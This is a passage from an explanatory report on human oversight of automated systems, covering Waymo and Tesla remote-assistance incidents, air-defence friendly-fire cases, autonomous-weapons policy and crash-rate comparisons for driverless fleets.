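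Monitoring where the agent was looking would not have prevented this error. Clearer video or a second agent who answers independently might help. Waymo could also require stronger evidence before its cars pass a school bus than before they wait for one, because passing one wrongly could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily causes only a short delay.

#### The software fault behind other school-bus incidents

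Waymo had a problem with school buses before January. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped or slowed down for a bus and then drove on before the bus turned off its signals. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all running the same generation of software.

Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend its service around schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. Waymo had finished installing the update by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident with the remote agent. The car did stop in that incident, so the incident alone does not show that the update failed. But an update that makes cars stop more reliably would not protect children if remote staff gave a car the wrong answer.

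NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools have documented six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

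Waymo has replied that it has received no citations involving school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. NHTSA will have to separate the incidents that software caused from those in which a person gave the car a wrong answer, because they need different remedies.

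#### Steering from a distance

Tesla's remote staff can drive a car as well as answer questions. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash in Houston after a Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road. A remote operator took control, drove the car onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026.

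A remote operator who steers the car needs a better view than one who only answers questions. A driver in the car can feel it tilt on a slope and lean over to see what is beside it, but a remote operator has to rely on camera video, which may arrive late. Low speed is therefore an important protection. At 2 mph, even a bad steering decision usually damages little more than the car, though it could still injure a small child the cameras missed.

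The Houston crash was the first for which Tesla entered a remote operator in the driver field of NHTSA's crash form. A search of that field would have missed the two earlier crashes.

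## Military incidents and the rules for autonomous weapons

Unlike road hazards, an enemy looks for an automated system's weaknesses. It may jam a radio link, disguise an attack as civilian traffic or launch more missiles at once than a crew can handle. Frizell and Weir (2024) point out in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that battle damage can also force a warship's crew to take over from automation at short notice. By then the crew may be out of practice, and their situation will probably be harder to understand than that of a driver resuming control on a motorway.

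Failing to act can also get people killed. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired at the aircraft. But a mistaken shot can kill friendly forces or civilians and, in the worst case, start a war.

Military failures are harder to study than crashes because armed forces keep much of the evidence secret. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews have supervised automated weapons for decades.

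### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to mistake for one another.

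During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes:

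- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered Patriot's electronic query, had a fault that the airmen didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

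The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect meant the system could not fire until someone ordered them to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare and not realising that the order would also allow them to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

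Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But friendly aircraft made up 2 of the 11 targets that US batteries engaged, or 18%, because enemy missiles were so rare. This is a form of the low-prevalence problem seen in the laboratory.

The crews were poorly prepared to catch those errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the Army did not build the findings into crew training, which was mostly rote drills. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also cut training and assigned less experienced people to its crews. In 1992, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. He later concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

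The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That might have helped the F/A-18 pilot, but the operators who shot down the Tornado already made the final decision to fire. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the display.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks many targets at once and helps a crew engage them. The ship's captain decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

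The crew misread those data. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor checked its identification signal and got a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had aimed the check at the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and may have picked up another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing.

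The captain had less than five minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The aircraft was flying towards him and did not answer his warnings. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy had also told its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that neither misreading was decisive, because the captain would have treated any unidentified aircraft the same way. That is plausible, but Crowe was judging his own forces, and his first public account had been wrong. He had said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators had found it was climbing and inside the corridor.

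More automation might have helped the crew if it had supported their analysis without choosing the action. Crowe recommended that the main display show whether a contact was ascending or descending, which the crew had to work out from changing numbers during a battle.

### Petrov's judgement, 1983

A person can also stop an automated error from spreading. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts how Oko, a Soviet satellite warning system, reported shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds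 had apparently fooled the satellites.

Petrov's success is very weak evidence of how often people in the loop succeed, although it is often used to argue for keeping them there. With one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery probability runs from 2.5% to 100%. Petrov later put his odds of being right at about even. If a real attack had begun with five missiles, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning. He also did not control the Soviet missiles, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to a launch.

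The case is also famous because it ended well. Human judgement was also involved three weeks earlier, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Petrov had some advantages over the Patriot and Vincennes crews, including an independent radar to compare with the satellites and no enemy closing in on his position.

### When a missile leaves seconds

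Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 28 kilometres away and needs ten seconds to establish its track. The ship's interceptor averages one kilometre per second and must hit the missile at least five kilometres from the ship. The crew has about a minute to decide if the missile travels at 300 metres per second, but about eight seconds if it travels at 1,000 metres per second.

If eight seconds isn't enough, a gate leaves the ship undefended, while a veto lets it fire even at an airliner.

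Patriot's record in 2003 illustrates the choice between a gate and a veto. Of the ten targets that US batteries engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. Had nobody been able to respond in time, a gate would have been safer for those ten targets only if a mistaken shot did more than nine times as much harm as letting a missile through. The missiles might have carried chemical warheads, so a veto was probably the better choice. By contrast, the only target that a battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Eleven cases are far too few to set a policy, but they suggest that the same battery might need a veto for one kind of target and a gate for another.

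In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) similarly prefer "management by consent", in which the operator must approve each action, because it keeps the operator engaged and reduces automation bias. They make an exception when almost no time is left. Hawley also accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

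Requiring human approval before firing can also make a response too slow. After the F/A-18's loss, Patriot crews could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this was often impractical against ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the war. The delay did no harm because no more missiles came.

### A weapon that repeats its mistake

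Scharre's main worry about fully autonomous weapons is that a faulty one could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it. The damage depends on how fast it fires and how long it takes to stop. For example, a weapon that fires every ten seconds and takes two minutes to stop would fire about 12 times. Other weapons with the same software could make the same mistake at the same time, as in the earlier example of the driverless car fleet. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately.

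In 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African military exercise and killed nine soldiers. The army blamed a mechanical fault, so the accident provides little evidence about targeting software, but it shows how much harm a fast-firing weapon can do before anyone can react.

Requiring approval for each shot should limit such runaways, although people can repeat mistakes too. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The crew ejected and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which blamed the captain's decision to fire. The investigation also found that the identification system had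 failed without the sailors on duty knowing, and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and the Navy listed the lack of joint training among the causes.

Better automation could have prevented some of these shootings. A working identification system would have protected the Tornado, and probably the Gettysburg's targets. Because software has no life to protect, designers could also make it hold fire when a frightened crew would shoot. But an enemy can exploit any fixed rule. For example, attackers would fly in civilian corridors if a ship never fired at aircraft there.

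Nobody has published the figures needed to settle the argument, such as the rate of mistaken shots in each firing mode, and recent incidents may not supply them either. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew survived. US CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a phrase that could suggest a missile battery. But sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible, which would mean a pilot made the mistake.

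### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, both sides use small drones that an operator steers by live video. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target, and hills or buildings can block the signal when the drone flies low. Some drones therefore have terminal guidance. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the video and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

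Once a drone loses its link, the operator is out of the loop, as with a homing missile. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the operator has to mark the target from two kilometres away, nobody can call off the attack for more than a minute. In that time, the software might switch to a similar vehicle nearby, soldiers might surrender or a civilian might approach.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would cut the number of drones needed per hit from five to ten down to one or two. This is probably the best public estimate, but it draws heavily on people who build and use the drones, and it doesn't show how often the drones hit the wrong target. Using fewer drones per target could endanger fewer bystanders,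 or armies could attack more targets.

Besides terminal guidance, both sides counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the cable, so the operator can steer or abort until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

A drone that searches for its own target after losing its link raises a harder problem, because no person has chosen what it attacks. Activists say armies have already used drones that strike independently, but only in a few cases, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

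### What the rules require

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control every shot. A commander who understands a weapon and decides where, when and why to use it may have exercised enough judgement.

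The directive sets some firmer requirements. Developers must test weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. If a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link, it may continue only against targets that an operator has already selected. This rule permits the terminal guidance described above, but a drone that then finds its own target counts as autonomous.

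The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. The exemption makes sense when a crew has eight seconds to respond, but it also means that systems much like Patriot receive less scrutiny.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a stricter rule. They generally argue that a person should understand the weapon and the circumstances of each attack, and be able to intervene or set tight limits on targets, area and duration. Many also want to ban weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict. The term has no agreed definition, and the US objects that "control" could suggest a need for manual operation even where automation is more accurate.

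The Tornado case shows why the wording of the rules matters less than the conditions in which people work. The Patriot crew had legal authority, a minute to decide and the power not to fire, but they lacked the information they needed to decide well. Hawley says that US air defences have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and that officials often treated the presence of an operator as enough to meet it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems that covers Patriot and Vincennes, argues that automation has left operators with too small a role in targeting decisions.

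In February 2026, a dispute over autonomous weapons broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

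OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The strength of that limit depends on Pentagon policy, and Directive 3000.09 leaves the Pentagon considerable room to decide what human judgement requires.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". The conference president expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states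 could regulate.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement to hold UN talks leaves open whether any rules will be binding. Since the convention's members decide by consensus, any one of them can block a text.

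## Crash rates of vehicle fleets at different levels of supervision

Statistics are better for road traffic than for air defence, because some companies publish both their crashes and the miles their cars have driven, which gives a crash rate. But nobody has published enough data to show whether the same automation on the same roads does less harm with a human supervisor or without one. Researchers have instead compared supervised and unsupervised cars separately with ordinary human driving, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

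### Why raw rates mislead

Drivers mostly use partial automation on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile. A system that drivers used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as driving elsewhere, even if it had no effect on crashes.

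Reporting rules create a bias in the other direction. Until June 2025, US companies testing driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read 736 crash reports from automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them. The share was 18% on roads with speed limits up to 25 mph and 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph. A simple count also gives slow scrapes and fast collisions the same weight.

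National statistics usually count crashes, while a company counts its own cars that have crashed. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles by the national method, but one per 100 miles for a company that owns one of the cars. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a company's rate with the lower figure makes its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

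Tow-aways are another poor measure, because companies tow cars that can't restart their automation even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal reports on automated cars, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other party's vehicle needed it.

Two more problems particularly affect crash comparisons for supervised cars. New cars have safety features that older ones lack, so a new car with automation should crash less often than the average car even if the automation adds no benefit. Drivers may also take over just before a crash, which then counts as manual driving unless the analyst looks back far enough to see that the automation had been on.

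### Partial automation compared with emergency braking

Many new cars have emergency braking whether or not they have partial automation, so the useful comparison is between cars with both and cars with emergency braking alone.

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which works with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared insurance claims for cars with different levels of driver assistance. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. On BMWs, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% when adaptive cruise control was added, but partial automation brought no further reduction. Cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because BMWs with that feature also had a better version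 of emergency braking.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps in car parks, where partial automation is irrelevant. Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes on freeways and similar roads in 17 states, and only at the types that partial automation might prevent. The Nissan results looked promising at first:

| Crash type | Change with partial automation, freeways | Change with partial automation, roads up to 35 mph |
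|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, compared with emergency braking alone | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure, compared with lane-departure prevention alone | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

But drivers rarely use partial automation on slow roads, so it can't explain most of the reduction in crashes there. Something else about these cars or their owners probably lowered the crash rate on both kinds of road. Better headlights may be one reason, since the lane-departure difference was larger in the dark. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departures than those with lane-departure prevention alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

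These studies could have missed a real benefit. They covered early systems, and Cicchino knew which cars had the feature but not when drivers were using it. In another study, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it. The possible benefit is also small, because the relevant crash types on interstates make up only 6% of police-reported crashes. If drivers used the automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

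IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like "power windows or heated seats". The evidence supports that conclusion for the systems studied, but it doesn't show that partial automation is harmless, because the machine's smoother driving could be offsetting the driver's poorer attention.

### What Tesla's figures compare

Tesla reports much larger benefits for its own partial automation, FSD. Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) give these figures for "major" collisions:

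| How people were driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 830 | 4.39 billion | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | About 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| US average | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the US average but only 2.4 times as safe as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. The second comparison is fairer because the cars are similar. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of an earlier Tesla release, Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old. Using the highway figures from that release, he calculated that FSD was only 1.8 times as safe as manually driven Teslas, and he doubted even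 that figure.

The US average also uses a different definition of a collision. It includes vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing, whereas Tesla mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired. Some cars need towing when no airbag fired, so Tesla's count is lower for the same driving. Tesla chose the national database it considered closest to its own definition and acknowledges that differences remain. It also had no national figures split between highways and other roads, so it used the ratio from its own manually driven cars.

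Drivers choose when to use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), and Koopman expects them to choose easier miles. FSD also reportedly switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive a dangerous stretch of road. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash, Tesla would therefore count it as a crash under manual driving.

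The five-second limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For FSD's crash rate to match that of manually driven Teslas, about 1,000 crashes would have to move from the manual total to FSD's, which is only 830. The choice of roads and conditions could have a larger effect, but Tesla has not published enough detail to measure it.

Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety figures inflated about threefold. In Europe, Tesla reports 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving (Alvarez, 2026, *Europe*). That figure covers 65 million kilometres, less than 1% of the distance in the US figures, and as in the US, the FSD distance may include a larger share of easy driving.

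Koopman also criticises Tesla for publishing no separate figure for deaths. He knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the car was too badly damaged to send any data. Since a driver is supposed to be watching, even perfect figures would measure how safe the driver and FSD are together, not how safe FSD would be alone.

### How many crashes did safety drivers prevent?

Measuring what a supervisor contributes requires knowing what the car would have done without one. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated this for Waymo's test cars near Phoenix. Trained operators supervised 6.1 million miles of automated driving there in 2019. The cars drove another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

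Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could replay the moment in a simulator:

1. The simulator started from the car's recorded position and speed, with the sensor data from the road and the software that was running at the time.
2. The software drove on for a few seconds as if nobody had intervened.
3. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.
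4. If they still touched, Waymo estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. For example, the software might slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator might take over and keep driving. A replay might show the car behind running into the slowing Waymo, but the driver behind would probably have braked too.

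There were 20 actual contacts, and the simulations predicted 27 more if the operators had not taken over. The operators prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. They also made two of the actual contacts less severe, which brings the share they prevented or made less severe to 62%. The eight most serious events were severe enough to set off an airbag, and five of those were simulated.

With only 47 events, the 57% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 70%. It also measures the recovery probability imperfectly, because other road users' mistakes contributed to nearly all the events. In 14 of the actual contacts, someone drove into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stopped, and an operator can do little about that. Excluding rear-end collisions, the operators prevented or softened 27 of the remaining 31 contacts, or 87%.

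More than 99.9% of takeovers did not prevent a contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers for the 27 contacts prevented. Many were presumably routine, and the rest happened because drivers had to act before they could be sure a crash was coming.

The figure applies to Waymo's 2019 software. Waymo didn't replay the events with newer software because engineers had already used those events to improve it, so the results would have looked too good. The test area had speed limits of 45 mph or less, and driverless trips stopped in heavy rain and dust storms. Waymo used its own models to predict how other people would have reacted, and each model gave a single response, although real drivers vary. The result is good evidence that attentive, trained operators prevented many collisions when supervising an immature system, but it can't show how many they would prevent today.

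Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without operators would be more direct. Teoh and colleagues found 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that people would or might have reported to the police. Sixty-four involved driverless cars and 25 involved supervised ones. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate the supervised rate.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

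Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes them whoever was at fault. For the human rate, it uses police reports and traffic data from the same areas, without freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published percentages and differences imply these totals:

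| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, the 95% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes only in the last row. If people also fail to report some serious crashes, the first two rows slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

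*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than with human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. In Waymo's latest data, the intersection figure is still 96%, but rear-end collisions are only 48% rarer than with human drivers and now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely caused such collisions. They hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

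#### How independent results differ

Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for mileage but not for the human benchmark. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

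The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Part of the gap exists because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo focuses on the busiest streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

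Across all cities, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.2 after the same allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is roughly 69% below that adjusted rate and 82% below Waymo's own benchmark. Neither percentage is exact because the years and the mix of cities differ, but Waymo's rate is much lower than both benchmarks.

Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. About half of Waymo's driverless cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Among crashes that met a minimum severity, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving all driverless cars, 44% of those involving occupied driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between all driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and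 that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes, which is a strong argument that the cars do crash less.

Vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

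The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A crash rate below that average means that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would prevent crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be a harder benchmark to beat. The average also covers driving for all purposes, because nobody publishes comparable figures for taxis and ride-hailing.

#### Deaths

Waymo gives no separate rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one over the 50 million miles studied. Waymo had none, which could easily be luck.

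Over 271 million miles, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes. Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time and none about one time in 400, so chance could explain three but is a poor explanation for none. Serious injuries fell, so deaths probably did too, but the published totals don't prove it.

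#### Other operators

Waymo's results don't apply to driverless cars in general. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver in the study period, but these data don't show whether that was high or low for the distance driven. The lack of mileage data also prevents a fair comparison with Tesla's robotaxis. The US reporting rules don't cover Chinese operators' driving in China.

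Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. But Waymo accounts for most of the crashes in the study, and the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often any company's cars crash.

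### When the whole fleet needs help

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a collision. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

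Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote-assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Requesting confirmation was a precaution that would have been sensible for a single car at a single broken light.

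In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. In 2023, Cruise said it had about one for every 15 to 20. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because a fleet needs fewer agents if its cars need help less often or if each request takes less time to handle.

A ratio of agents to cars that is generous on a normal day can be too low when all the cars have the same problem at once. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, they send about 17 requests a minute, which keeps about eight agents busy. Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every five minutes of driving. The agents can't keep up, and at any moment about 300 cars are stopped, each for about two minutes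 at a time. Doubling the staff would clear this queue but would leave most agents idle on ordinary days.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings.

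## Fallback control: designs and their record in tests and service

The Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the power cut were waiting for a person to answer. Any automated system needs a fallback for when its main controller fails or reaches its limits. Its designers have to decide what takes over, how fast it must act, and what state it should leave the system in.

| Fallback | What takes over | How fast | End state | Example |
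|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A driver, pilot or remote operator | Seconds to minutes | Whatever the person chooses | The user of a level 3 car |
| Machine | A second controller | Often well under a second | One that the designers chose in advance | A backup computer that stops a driverless car |
| Passive | Nothing that needs power or a decision | Almost at once | At rest | A lift whose spring-loaded brake closes when the power fails |

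A passive safe state is the most dependable fallback where it exists, because nothing has to keep working to maintain it. Cars come close to having one, because their minimal risk condition is normally a stop. A car needs no controller once it has stopped, but it needs working brakes, and usually steering, for the seconds it takes to stop.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give circling as a substitute, since an aircraft can repeat a safe circle many times. But the fuel eventually runs out, so the fallback must also be able to find a runway and land, which takes many minutes of correct control.

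### Spare channels and voting

The simplest machine fallback is a spare copy of the main system. With two copies, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can take a vote:

1. Each channel calculates its own value.
2. The voter uses the middle one. If three channels report airspeeds of 250, 252 and 90 knots, it uses 250, whereas an average would give 197.
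3. If one channel keeps disagreeing, the voter excludes it.
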